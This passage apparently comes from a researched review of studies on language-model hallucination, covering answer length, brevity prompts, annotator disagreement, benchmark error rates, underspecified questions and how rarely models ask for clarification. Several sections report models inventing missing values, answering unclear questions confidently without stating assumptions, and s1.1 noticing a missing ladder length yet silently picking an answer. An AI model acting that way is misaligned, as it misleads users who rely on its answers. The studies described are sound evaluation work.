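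The researchers also told models to list only facts they were sure of and then stop. Llama 3 often stopped before making false claims, but Pythia barely changed. These are old models, and Pythia had no post-training, so the experiment is best read as showing what pretraining alone produces.

Zhao and colleagues ran a more controlled test on GPT-4o. They asked the model for biographies of 183 people, each about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words long, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 topics other than people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

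A longer biography therefore contains more false claims because it makes more claims and a larger share of them are false. If every 100 words contained 15 claims, a 100-word biography would have 0.8 false claims on average, and a 500-word one would have 7.1. If reliability had stayed at 94.5%, the longer biography would have had 4.1, so the fall in reliability accounts for the other three.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for this fall:

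- **Early errors cause later ones.** They altered the first sentence of each biography to make it false and let GPT-4o continue. The rest of the text was about as accurate as before (91.2% of claims supported, against 90.8%).
- **A long text is harder to continue accurately.** They asked for a section on the person's early life, varied its length, and then scored a 200-word section on the person's career. Accuracy in the career section stayed close to 92.5%.
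- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one part of a life with 200 words on each of two parts. Covering two parts raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, although the total length was the same.

The results favour the last explanation, at least for GPT-4o, the only model tested. This explanation also fits Ivgi and colleagues' observation that correct answers come first. If it is right, length reduces accuracy when a request requires more detail than the model reliably knows, so a long answer about a well-documented subject need not be much less accurate than a short one.

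In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) gave models an opening question and two follow-up questions. When the questions called for cited sources, error rates rose in later replies, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply reappeared. On coding questions, error rates fell, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the requests narrowing from broad tasks, such as building a program, to fixing one function, which left less room for invention. This is some evidence that giving models more freedom increases errors, although the later requests also differed from the early ones in other ways.

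### Why asking for a short answer can raise errors

Asking a model for brief answers can make hallucination worse, even if long answers exhaust its reliable knowledge. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models under two kinds of system prompt (a developer's standing instruction to a model), one neutral and one asking for brief answers. Eleven of the models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation when told to be brief, with drops of up to 20%.

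Many of these questions came from satirical articles and had a false premise. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won an election. No country had such a plan, but in the researchers' example a model answered that it was Italy and described a confidential agreement between the two governments.

Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that brevity hurts accuracy because a good rebuttal takes more words than a direct answer. The model has to reject the premise, explain the mistake and give the correct information. This is plausible, but Phare did not test it directly. A correction can also be short, such as "No country has such a plan", so an instruction to be brief may also reduce accuracy by making a direct answer seem more appropriate than a correction.

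The findings about length are compatible because they concern different questions, and neither experiment supports a general rule that shorter answers are safer. In a biography of a real person, where the premise is sound, each extra sentence is another chance for error. When a question asks about a plan that doesn't exist, extra sentences give the model room to correct the false premise. The scoring also differed. Zhao and colleagues counted claims, while in Phare, three language models judged whole answers by majority vote.

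Phare also shows that models can hallucinate when an underspecified request calls for a very short, tightly constrained answer. In one test, the model had to turn a user's request into a command for another program. Accuracy fell most when the user left out a required detail, because models tended to make up the missing value instead of withholding the command.

### How well people agree on what is false

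Researchers check automatic scorers against human judgements, but people often disagree about which words in an open-ended answer are wrong. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 150 Chinese answers from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which annotators highlight the parts they consider hallucinated. On average, 46% of annotator pairs treated a token the same way when highlighting, less than the 50% expected if they had tossed a coin for each token.

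Annotators disagree partly about where an error begins and ends. One may highlight a noun, and another the whole sentence around it. Liu, Chen and colleagues therefore asked 40 people to correct the answers, and treated whatever they deleted as hallucinated. Agreement rose to 76%. Better tools may account for some of the increase, because the new annotators could also use Google or GPT-4o, while the original ones had only Wikipedia.

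Annotators agree more when someone else has already separated the claims. In Fan and colleagues' study, two annotators judged more than 120 claims from answers to research questions and agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the cited source supported the claim. The measures are not identical, but the gap suggests that much of the disagreement over free text is about where one claim ends and the next begins.

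Liu, Chen and colleagues also compared 59 open-ended questions with 91 that had a definite list or number as their answer. They found no significant difference in how much annotators deleted or how well they agreed, although they had expected more deletion and less agreement for the open-ended answers. The annotators did add more information to the open-ended answers. These results are weak evidence about how often models hallucinate, because Mu-SHROOM's creators had picked answers that appeared to contain hallucinations. They do suggest that errors are not much harder for annotators to agree on when the question is open-ended.

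### Error rates of recent models

The most up-to-date rates come from short factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. In the earlier ten-question example, model A never abstained, so its hallucination rate is 100%, although its selective risk is 40%. Model B abstained on four questions and got one wrong, so its rate is 20%.

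Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4% each, so neither answered more than about 4% of all the questions wrongly. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, is next at 8%. A model can evidently have a low rate without knowing much if it abstains.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, on a scale that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate would then be about 57% of the questions it did not get right, but its selective risk would be only about 13% of the questions it answered. A user who sees only the 57% could easily think most of the model's answers are wrong.

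These results are much better than those of a year earlier. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, even the leading models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%. The questions have since changed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also attributes that model's gains on Artificial Analysis' overall index partly to lower hallucination.

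Good results on this test are weak evidence that a model handles ambiguous questions well, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised such questions when it updated the set. The revision makes the test a fairer measure of knowledge, but it removes many of the cases in which a model might answer a question the user did not mean.

Tests with short questions don't show how a model behaves in long answers. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained far more on short questions than in long, open-ended replies. A model can decline a short question if it doesn't know the answer, but in a long reply it has to leave out each doubtful detail while still writing about the rest.

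Measurements of long answers vary enormously with the subject. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 figures for the GPT-5 family, which put its hallucination rate at around 1% on LongFact, a set of requests for long factual answers, even without web access. LongFact's topics are ones that many websites cover. HalluHard asks about legal cases, medical guidelines, research papers and code, often in obscure areas, and requires citations for factual claims. These were the average rates for some of the models:

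| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

HalluHard counts a claim as hallucinated if the cited source does not exist or does not support it, even if the claim is true. For code, it counts a whole response as hallucinated if any element is invented. A high rate therefore does not mean that most of what a model wrote was false. In the research questions, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 39% to 7%, but 30% still contained details that the source did not support. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the table. Even so, these results contrast sharply with those on short questions such as SimpleQA, where GPT-5-thinking with web search had already reached 95% accuracy.

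*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 audit by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tested chatbots in a way that comes closer to everyday use. Staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They scored the replies for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central misinformation about the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and one at one point failed to give a coherent answer.

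Several chatbots also gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such a question is underspecified if the user does not mention where they live. For example, most working-age adults pay for NHS prescriptions in England but not in the other three nations. A reply that presents the charge as a rule for the whole United Kingdom is false, and a claim-level scorer should count it as an error. If the reply is "You pay a charge for each prescription", with no place stated, the scorer's verdict depends on which nation's rules it happens to look up.

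## Experiments and correlations: the same question asked clearly and unclearly

To test whether unclear questions lead to more errors, researchers can collect many questions and compare the unclear ones with the clear ones, or they can ask the same question both clearly and unclearly. The second method gives stronger evidence because the subject stays the same.

In both experiments and correlational studies, the result depends on what counts as an error. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has two right answers: Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A scorer whose answer key lists only Johansson would mark "Sterling Holloway" wrong, just like an answer that is false for both films.

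### Vague questions and wrong answers in 13 standard tests

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, made the largest comparison, using GPT-4o and 369,837 questions from 13 standard tests. They call these "real-world queries", although many come from science exams and trivia quizzes. The procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-4o labelled each question for features that can make language hard for people to understand. It applied the label "lack of specificity" if a question left out a time, place or entity, had several plausible readings, or set a vague task. "Tell me about Tesla" gets the label, but a request to summarise Tesla's earnings call for the last quarter of 2024 in five bullet points does not.
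2. GPT-4o wrote six paraphrases of each question and answered all six.
3. A program compared each answer with the test's reference answer, using a language model's verdict and two measures of how similar the wording was. The verdict carried 60% of the weight and the cut-off was 50%, so the verdict alone decided every case.
4. The researchers called a question "safe" if none of the six answers counted as a hallucination, "borderline" if one to three did, and "risky" if four or more did.

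They then fitted an ordinal regression, a statistical model that estimates how strongly each feature is associated with a worse category when the other features stay the same. The odds ratio for lack of specificity is 2.38, which means a vague question has 2.38 times the odds of falling into a worse category. If 25% of a group of specific questions were risky, about 44% of otherwise similar vague questions would be.

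| Feature of the question | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 |
| Several subordinate clauses | 1.76 |
| Negation | 1.36 |
| Pronouns with nothing to refer back to | 1.24 |
| Rare words | 1.10 |
| Specialised subject | 1.00 |
| Clear purpose | 0.85 |
| Answerability | 0.33 |

Answerability has the strongest association, but it is nearly circular, because GPT-4o labeled a question answerable if it had a verifiable answer in the supplied text or in widely known facts, and a model should get those questions right. About 93% of the questions had this label.

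Risk also varied with the format of the answer. About 8% of questions were risky when the model could find the answer in a supplied passage, compared with 23% of multiple-choice questions and 45% of questions that called for a free-form answer. Risk rose sharply with question length only in the free-form group.

The free-form questions differed from the others in more than format, so the comparison does not show that open-ended questions cause hallucination. They came without a passage or a list of options, so the model had to rely on memory. Most had one short expected answer, such as a name, so they were not open-ended in the way a request for a biography is. Some came from SQuAD, a dataset whose questions were written by people looking at a passage. Without the passage, such a question can lose the context that made it clear.

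### Why these results are only correlations

Watson and colleagues didn't reword any vague questions to make them specific. Vague questions may also be about more obscure subjects, in which case GPT-4o might have got them wrong even with clear wording.

The odds ratios above come from a regression that ignores which test each question came from. If vague questions are concentrated in the harder tests, some of the 2.38 reflects the difficulty of those tests. The researchers therefore also compared vague and specific questions that were similar in source, format and other features. Vague questions were still 20 to 21 percentage points more likely to be risky. This makes the result more convincing, but the comparison adjusts only for what the researchers measured, which did not include how well known each subject is.

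Pooled results on question length can be misleading. Across all the tests, longer questions were less risky, with an odds ratio of 0.81, but among free-form questions they were riskier. This is probably because the measure of length included any supplied passage, so the longest questions were also the easiest.

The outcome measure is also a problem, because any answer that did not match the reference answer was counted as a hallucination. A true answer such as "Sterling Holloway" would count as one if the reference were Scarlett Johansson. Vague questions have more readings, and therefore more true answers that this method would score as hallucinations. Even a perfect adjustment for difficulty would not fix this.

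### Rewriting unclear questions

Huang and colleagues, whose question about the richest club appeared earlier, went further by changing the wording of questions. They took 3,824 questions from four standard tests and used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to label each one as fully specified or underspecified. It labelled 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, as underspecified, and 53% of those in FRAMES, whose questions require several facts. These shares are rough because the model's labels matched existing ones on only 71% of 855 questions, and on 77% of a smaller set that an expert had checked.

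GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the underspecified questions to make them clear. Each model answered the questions the other had rewritten. The researchers scored the answers mainly by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit, so "Manchester United" would score 50% against "Manchester City".

| Test | GPT-4o, original → rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original → rewritten |
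|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% → 57.3% | 38.8% → 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% → 51.8% | 41.2% → 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% → 83.6% | 76.0% → 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% → 41.6% | 37.1% → 46.5% |

When language models judged the answers by meaning instead, GPT-4o's score on Natural Questions still rose, from 58.0% to 73.4%, so the gain does not come only from the way F1 counts words.

But the rewriting model had access to the reference answer, and it was told to make sure that the new question "can be directly answered with the provided short answer without dispute". Three of the rewrites show what this allowed it to do.

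**The rewrite could specify the intended reading.** One question asked which month came second in the Roman calendar. GPT-4o answered February, which was true of the later calendar, but the reference answer was April. The rewritten question specified the early calendar, in which March came first, and GPT-4o then answered April. A real user could have added the same detail.

Rewriting a question to make it clearer could also answer part of it. One question asked who was King of Siam during the sixth-deadliest single-day terrorist attack in US history. GPT-4o replied that there was no such king, because Siam had become Thailand in 1939. The rewritten question identified the attack as the Bath School bombing and gave its date in 1927, and GPT-4o then correctly named King Prajadhipok. A user asking the original question might not have known which attack it was.

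**Rewriting a question could hide a faulty answer key.** A third question asked for the code name of a landing barge that provided hot meals. The reference answer was Operation Neptune, which was the naval part of the Normandy landings, not a barge. The rewritten question asked for the code name of the naval assault instead, so the reference answer fitted.

Only the first kind of change clarifies what a user meant. The measured gain reflects all three kinds, so it is an upper bound on what clarification alone would achieve, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They checked whether the rewritten questions gave away the answers by using the same words, and found little overlap. That check would miss the Siam question, which supplies a necessary fact without naming the king.

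However, Qwen3-4B still labelled at least about 14% of the rewritten questions in each test as underspecified. Better rewriting might have helped with those, so the bound is approximate.

### Removing the subject of a question

A cleaner experiment removes something from a clear question, because the second version can then be written without consulting the answer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) did this with 142 factual questions, removing each question's main referent, the person or thing it was about. A question about the tribe of which Geronimo was a chief became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They put both versions to five models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They published their hypotheses before scoring any replies.

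With 142 questions and five models, there were 710 prompts of each kind. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| | Clear question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 710 | 710 |
| Model asked for clarification or declined | 12 | 239 |
| Model attempted an answer | 698 | 471 |
| Correct answers | 425 | 226 |
| Wrong answers | 273 | 245 |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 39.1% | 52.0% |
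| Wrong answers as a share of all prompts | 38.5% | 34.5% |

Selective risk, the share of attempted questions that the models answered wrongly, rose from 39.1% (273/698) to 52.0% (245/471). But wrong answers fell from 38.5% (273/710) to 34.5% (245/710) of all prompts, because the models attempted far fewer questions.

A user who has received an answer to an unclear question can use the 52.0% figure to judge how likely it is to be wrong. A developer can use the 34.5% figure to estimate how many wrong answers a given number of such questions will produce. Unclear questions led to fewer wrong answers overall, but a larger share of the answers given were wrong, because correct answers fell by almost half, far more than wrong answers did.

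Selective risk can also rise because a model attempts a different set of questions. To rule this out, Sadi and colleagues looked at the 469 cases where a model attempted both versions of a question. In 97 of them, the model was right on the clear version and wrong on the shortened one, and in 20 the reverse happened. The error rate therefore rose by 77/469, or about 16 percentage points. This is slightly more than the overall rise of 13 points, so the missing referent made attempted answers less likely to match the answer key.

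The size of the effect varied between models. Gemma 3 27B's selective risk rose from 41.7% to 60.0%, while Nemotron 3 Super's rose only from 40.7% to 43.5%. All five models asked for clarification or declined at similar rates, between 32% and 36%.

### Wrong answers that sound like right ones

Users could partly protect themselves if models sounded less sure when guessing. Sadi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the wrong answers across both versions of the questions contained no hedge. Removing the referent made little difference. Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the shortened questions and 22.3% of those to the clear ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

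Hedges carried some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. But if we took one wrong and one right answer at random and guessed from the wording alone which was wrong, we would succeed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Some of the "unhedged" answers contained a weak sign of doubt, because the scoring rules put words such as "likely" in the same middle category as plain statements.

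Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to the shortened questions named the subject the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. The other 444 gave readers no direct sign that the model had filled a gap.

### How scoring affected the experiment

The study also shows how easily scorers can mistake a clarifying question for a wrong answer. Two of the researchers scored the replies and agreed closely with each other, but both had made this mistake many times. An audit before the final analysis moved 247 replies to the abstention category, 238 of them replies to shortened questions. If all 238 had counted as wrong answers, selective risk on those questions would have been 68% instead of 52%.

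Fourteen of the 142 questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models weren't given, so even their "clear" versions were unanswerable. Without these questions, selective risk rose from 34.1% to 48.8%, slightly more than it did with them. The scorers could also tell from the wording which version of a question they were scoring, and the standing instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have made models less likely to ask questions.

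The main limit is that the researchers scored both versions against the original answer key. If a model replied to "Of which tribe was this chief?" with "Sitting Bull was a Hunkpapa Lakota chief", the statement would be true but would not match the key's answer for Geronimo. The rise to 52.0% therefore measures how often models failed to give the answer that the original question called for, not how often they said something false.

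### Well-supported reports that miss the point

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured these two kinds of failure separately in three deep research agents, which run many searches, read the results and write a long report. The agents were DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with the same search tools as DR Tulu.

To find out what people leave out, the research team collected questions that three junior researchers had put to DR Tulu over two weeks and then reworded because the first report was unsatisfactory. In 176 cases, the final question contained information that the first had lacked. The first question lacked a limit on the scope, such as a period or population, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. The team then used GPT-5.4 mini to remove the same kinds of detail from questions in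 three tests of long research answers, and checked the results.

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each report against the original, complete question. On ResearchQA, one of the three tests, it used a rubric, a list of points that a good answer to that question should cover. For two of the agents, it also measured citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany. These are the results when the question lost every removable detail:

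| Agent | Rubric score on ResearchQA | Citation precision on the other two tests |
|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79% → 29% | 50% → 51% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 61% → 22% | 71% → 69% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84% → 33% | Not measured |

On the other two tests, the reports' scores for meeting the user's original need fell by 26% to 53% in relative terms. Their sources supported their claims about as often as before, and neither change in citation precision was statistically significant.

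One question was about the benefits and risks of using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, as a mist to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu's report shifted towards patients coughing up blood from the lungs, with some discussion of nosebleeds, and its rubric score fell from 83% to 42%. Even if every statement in such a report were true and well supported, it would cover the wrong kind of bleeding for a surgeon treating a tonsillectomy patient.

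Vaguer wording did not always lower scores. DR Tulu scored 100% on a question about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe eczema even after the researchers removed the severity, because its report covered severe cases anyway. An answer about zeolite, a mineral that can purify biogas, scored higher when the question mentioned only "a mineral adsorbent". These are single examples, but they show that leaving out a detail matters only if the agent then assumes something else.

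Rubric scores were bound to fall somewhat, since neither an agent nor a human expert could know which details the researchers had deleted without asking. But the agents rarely asked. GPT-5.4 requested clarification on 13% to 18% of the vaguest questions, depending on the test, and the other two agents on no more than 2%. Fewer of the agents' search terms came from the user's question, and more had no visible source in the question, earlier searches or retrieved documents. The agents probably drew on what they had learned in training instead.

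### What citation precision misses

Wen and colleagues found no increase in unsupported citations when questions were underspecified. This finding is narrower than their conclusion that such questions do "not lead to more hallucination".

Citation precision covers only claims with a citation, so a report could contain invented statements without sources and still score perfectly. It also can't detect a claim that accurately repeats a false source. Because it is a proportion, it doesn't show the total number of faulty citations. If DR Tulu cited twice as many documents at the same precision, it would have twice as many faulty citations.

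The measurement also leaves out Tongyi DeepResearch, which does not provide explicit citations, and ResearchQA, which does not allow citations to be scored separately and is where rubric scores fell furthest overall. The lack of a significant change does not prove that there was none. GPT-5.4's precision fell by about two points, and a small real decline would be hard to tell from chance.

Citation precision is still the only measure in these four studies that would not penalise a true answer to the wrong question. It is also fairly close to the hallucination measure Fan and colleagues used in HalluHard.

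### Falsehoods or misdirected answers

Writers often say that ambiguity causes hallucination. Watson and colleagues describe vague questions as more prone to hallucination, while Wen and colleagues report no increase. These findings are compatible because the two groups counted different things.

| Measurement | What lowers the score | Does a true answer to another reading count against the model? |
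|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, risk category | Not matching the reference answer | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues, F1 | Not sharing words with the reference answer | Yes |
| Sadi and colleagues, selective risk | Not matching the original answer key | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues, rubric score | Missing points that the complete question called for | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues, citation precision | Citing a document that does not support the claim | No |

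The experiments show that leaving out information makes models less likely to give the answers users want. They do not show that it makes models say more false things, and there is reason to think it sometimes makes them say fewer.

Suppose a model picks reading d of a question q with probability P(d | q), and that e(d) is its chance of saying something false when it answers on that reading. Its overall chance of saying something false is

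Σ_d P(d | q) × e(d)

If the user had stated the intended reading d₀, the chance of a falsehood would have been e(d₀). An unclear question therefore leads to more falsehoods only if the model tends to pick readings on which it is less accurate than on the intended one. If the model picks the readings on which it is most accurate, an unclear question will lead to fewer falsehoods.

A hypothetical model always answers correctly about the cast of the 1967 *Jungle Book* but gives false answers about the 2016 film half the time. If a user asking about the 2016 film gives the year, 50% of the model's answers are false. If the user leaves out the year and the model answers about the 1967 film 80% of the time, only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% are false. But a scorer who accepts only the 2016 answer, Scarlett Johansson, would mark 90% of the answers wrong, including the 80% that are true of the earlier film. Leaving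 out the year therefore lowers the rate of false answers from 50% to 10% but raises the measured error rate from 50% to 90%.

### Evidence from questions with several listed answers

To see whether real models behave like this, researchers need tests that list the right answer for every reading. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, used AmbigQA, which is one such test. Their main subject is whether models recognise ambiguity, but they also scored the answers of ten models in several ways. These are the results for GPT-4.1 without retrieved documents:

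| Questions and scoring | Correct |
|---|---|
| Clear questions | 68.7% |
| Ambiguous questions, ordinary scoring | 53.2% |
| Ambiguous questions, accepting the answer for any listed reading | 63.5% |
| The same readings, each spelled out as a separate question | 55.0% |

Under ordinary scoring, GPT-4.1 scored 15.5 points lower on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. Accepting answers that are correct under any reading of the question closes 10.3 points of that gap. This suggests that about two thirds of the apparent harm from ambiguity comes from true answers that ordinary scoring rejected.

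The last row suggests that the ambiguous questions were also about harder facts. Even with the intended reading spelled out, GPT-4.1 was right only 55.0% of the time, well below its score on the clear questions. When the question was left ambiguous, it gave an answer that was true on some reading 63.5% of the time. All ten models had the same pattern, as we would expect if models tend to choose the reading they can answer most reliably.

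However, it is unclear what the 63.5% measures. In the text, Su and Cardie define it as the share of ambiguous questions to which the model's one answer matches any listed reading. The caption of their table suggests that it is instead the share of questions for which the model correctly answered at least one of the spelled-out versions. Only the definition in the text supports the argument above, because under the caption's definition the score would not measure how the model answers an ambiguous question.

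AmbigQA lists several answers to a question, but Tang and colleagues found that these lists are often incomplete or contain errors, and they built a more carefully checked set of 100 questions. If a list leaves out a valid reading, a true answer based on that reading counts as wrong.

Their main argument also helps explain why models give misdirected answers. They distinguish the readings a question allows from those a particular model can answer. Even the strongest model they tested could reliably answer far fewer readings than the questions had. A model with information about only one *Jungle Book* film has no second answer to compare with the first, so it may answer confidently and truthfully without any sign that the user could have meant another one.

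Reading a question differently does not always change its answer. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) gives correct answers, worked out by hand, for alternative readings of yes-or-no questions. In its sample from BoolQ, a dataset of search questions, every valid reading had the same answer as the original. In StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, about a third of the valid readings had a different answer. The number of answers to unintended readings that a test counts as errors therefore depends partly on which questions it contains.

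### When an unclear question could still produce a falsehood

Unclear questions could still be linked to false statements. A model may know none of the readings and invent one, as ChatGPT did when Kalai and colleagues asked what PGGB stands for. It might also mix two readings, giving the 2016 film's actor and the 1967 film's date in one sentence. GPT-4o's reply about the King of Siam was false on any reading, although that question was difficult as well as underspecified.

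A direct test would sort every answer to an unclear question into three groups: true on the intended reading, true only on another reading, and false on all readings. Sadi and colleagues have published all their models' replies, so other researchers could try this, but many of the replies would be impossible to sort. If a model answers "Of which tribe was this chief?" with "Apache" or "Lakota" and doesn't name the chief, the answer is true of some chiefs and false of others, as almost any real tribe would be. Researchers would have to use questions with a short, known list of readings or require the model to state which reading it had assumed.

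## Tests of whether models notice an unclear question and ask about it

A model could often avoid answering the wrong question by asking the user what they meant. To do that well, it has to tell unclear questions from clear ones, then ask about the unclear ones instead of answering them. Su and Cardie tested these two steps separately.

### Labelling a question as ambiguous and asking about it

Su and Cardie tested ten OpenAI, Claude and Qwen models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 1,000 questions from the AmbigQA dataset, which labels 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. (They refer to Claude 3.5 models in their text but to the 4.5 versions in one table.) In one test, the models replied to each question, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, checked the replies for answers, refusals and clarifying questions. In another, the models read a definition of ambiguity and labelled each question "ambiguous"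 or "unambiguous".

These are the results for five of the models, without retrieved documents:

| Model | Labelled ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Labelled ambiguous: clear questions | Asked about: ambiguous questions | Asked about: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
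| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models correctly labelled between 60% and about 80% of the ambiguous questions, but none of the ten asked a clarifying question about more than 4.9% of them, a pattern Su and Cardie call "knowing but not showing". Seven models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the other three answered between 86% and 93%.

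The results on clear questions weaken the claim that the models know when a question is ambiguous. GPT-4o labelled most of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also gave that label to most of the clear ones. Each model's average accuracy across the two groups was between 51% and 62%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

GPT-4 looks like the opposite of GPT-4o, since it called almost everything clear. A measure from signal detection theory shows that they differ mainly in how readily they use the label:

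d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of ambiguous questions that a model labels ambiguous, F is the share of clear questions that it labels ambiguous, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means that the model cannot distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. GPT-4o has a d′ of 0.55 and GPT-4 has 0.53. Under the measure's assumptions, either model, given one ambiguous question and one clear one, would pick out the ambiguous one about 65% of the time.

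Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in AmbigQA, since Tang and colleagues found that its lists of readings are incomplete. But GPT-4o also applied the label to 65% of the rewritten questions, each of which spells out a single reading.

The behavioural figures also have problems. GPT-5-nano's labels contradict each other for at least 7% of GPT-4.1's replies. It labelled these replies as containing an answer, no refusal and no question, but not as "only answered". According to Su and Cardie, the first test asked models to answer directly, which may have discouraged questions. Neither problem is large enough to explain the gap between 80% and 0.5%.

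### What retrieved documents changed

Su and Cardie repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages added to each question. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. Clarifying questions became even rarer among the models that had asked the most. Claude Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Claude Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%.

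The passages also made GPT-4o less likely to call questions ambiguous, so it labelled more of the clear questions correctly (64%, up from 38%) but fewer of the ambiguous ones (62%, down from 80%). Su and Cardie suggest that models take a relevant passage as a sign that the question is answerable, without checking whether the passage supports other readings. If so, a passage about the 2016 *Jungle Book* would make a model more confident in the answer "Scarlett Johansson", even if the user meant the 1967 film.

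### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues used a broader test, AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained.

Their definition of abstention is broad. When a question is underspecified, a model abstains if it asks for clarification or gives a balanced reply that covers several perspectives. It also abstains if it points out that a question is ambiguous and then answers every reading. Only a single answer with no caveat counts as a failure. A reply that named both *Jungle Book* actors and their films would therefore count as an abstention here, but as an answer in Su and Cardie's study. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the replies and agreed with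 human labels on 88% of a sample.

Kirichenko and colleagues break down recall by type of question for the same Llama model:

| Why the model should abstain | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Its information may be out of date | What is the audience score of a series' latest season? | 95% |
| The user's intent is unclear | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? | 82% |
| Nobody knows the answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
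| The answer is subjective | Who is the most innovative living inventor? | 73% |
| The context lacks a key detail | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Which of them wants to study science? | 69% |
| The premise is false | When did George Orwell write *Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |

The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, averaged 71% across all the datasets. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 66%, and the 405B version, about fifty times larger, averaged 68%. Performance varied far more between datasets. Recall was near zero on MediQ, a set of multiple-choice medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient. The listed options may have made guessing easier.

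### What reasoning training did to abstention

Many recent models are trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of this training by comparing two reasoning models with the models they were built from. Recall fell from 71% for Qwen2.5 32B to 43% for s1.1, and from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for a version of DeepSeek-R1, an average drop of 24 percentage points.

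In one failure, s1.1 was asked how fast the top of a sliding ladder would be moving when it was 3 metres above the ground, but was given neither the ladder's length nor the speed of its base. It noted in its reasoning that the length was missing, then tried several lengths. None gave a result that matched a multiple-choice option, and it picked 6√2 metres per second without mentioning the missing information.

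Kirichenko and colleagues also measured abstention after each stage of post-training in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published each intermediate version. Training on sample answers and human preferences improved abstention for most types of question, but not when the context lacked a key detail. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, lowered average recall by only one or two points. This kind of training is therefore unlikely to account for the whole 24-point drop, although reasoning models may receive much more of it.

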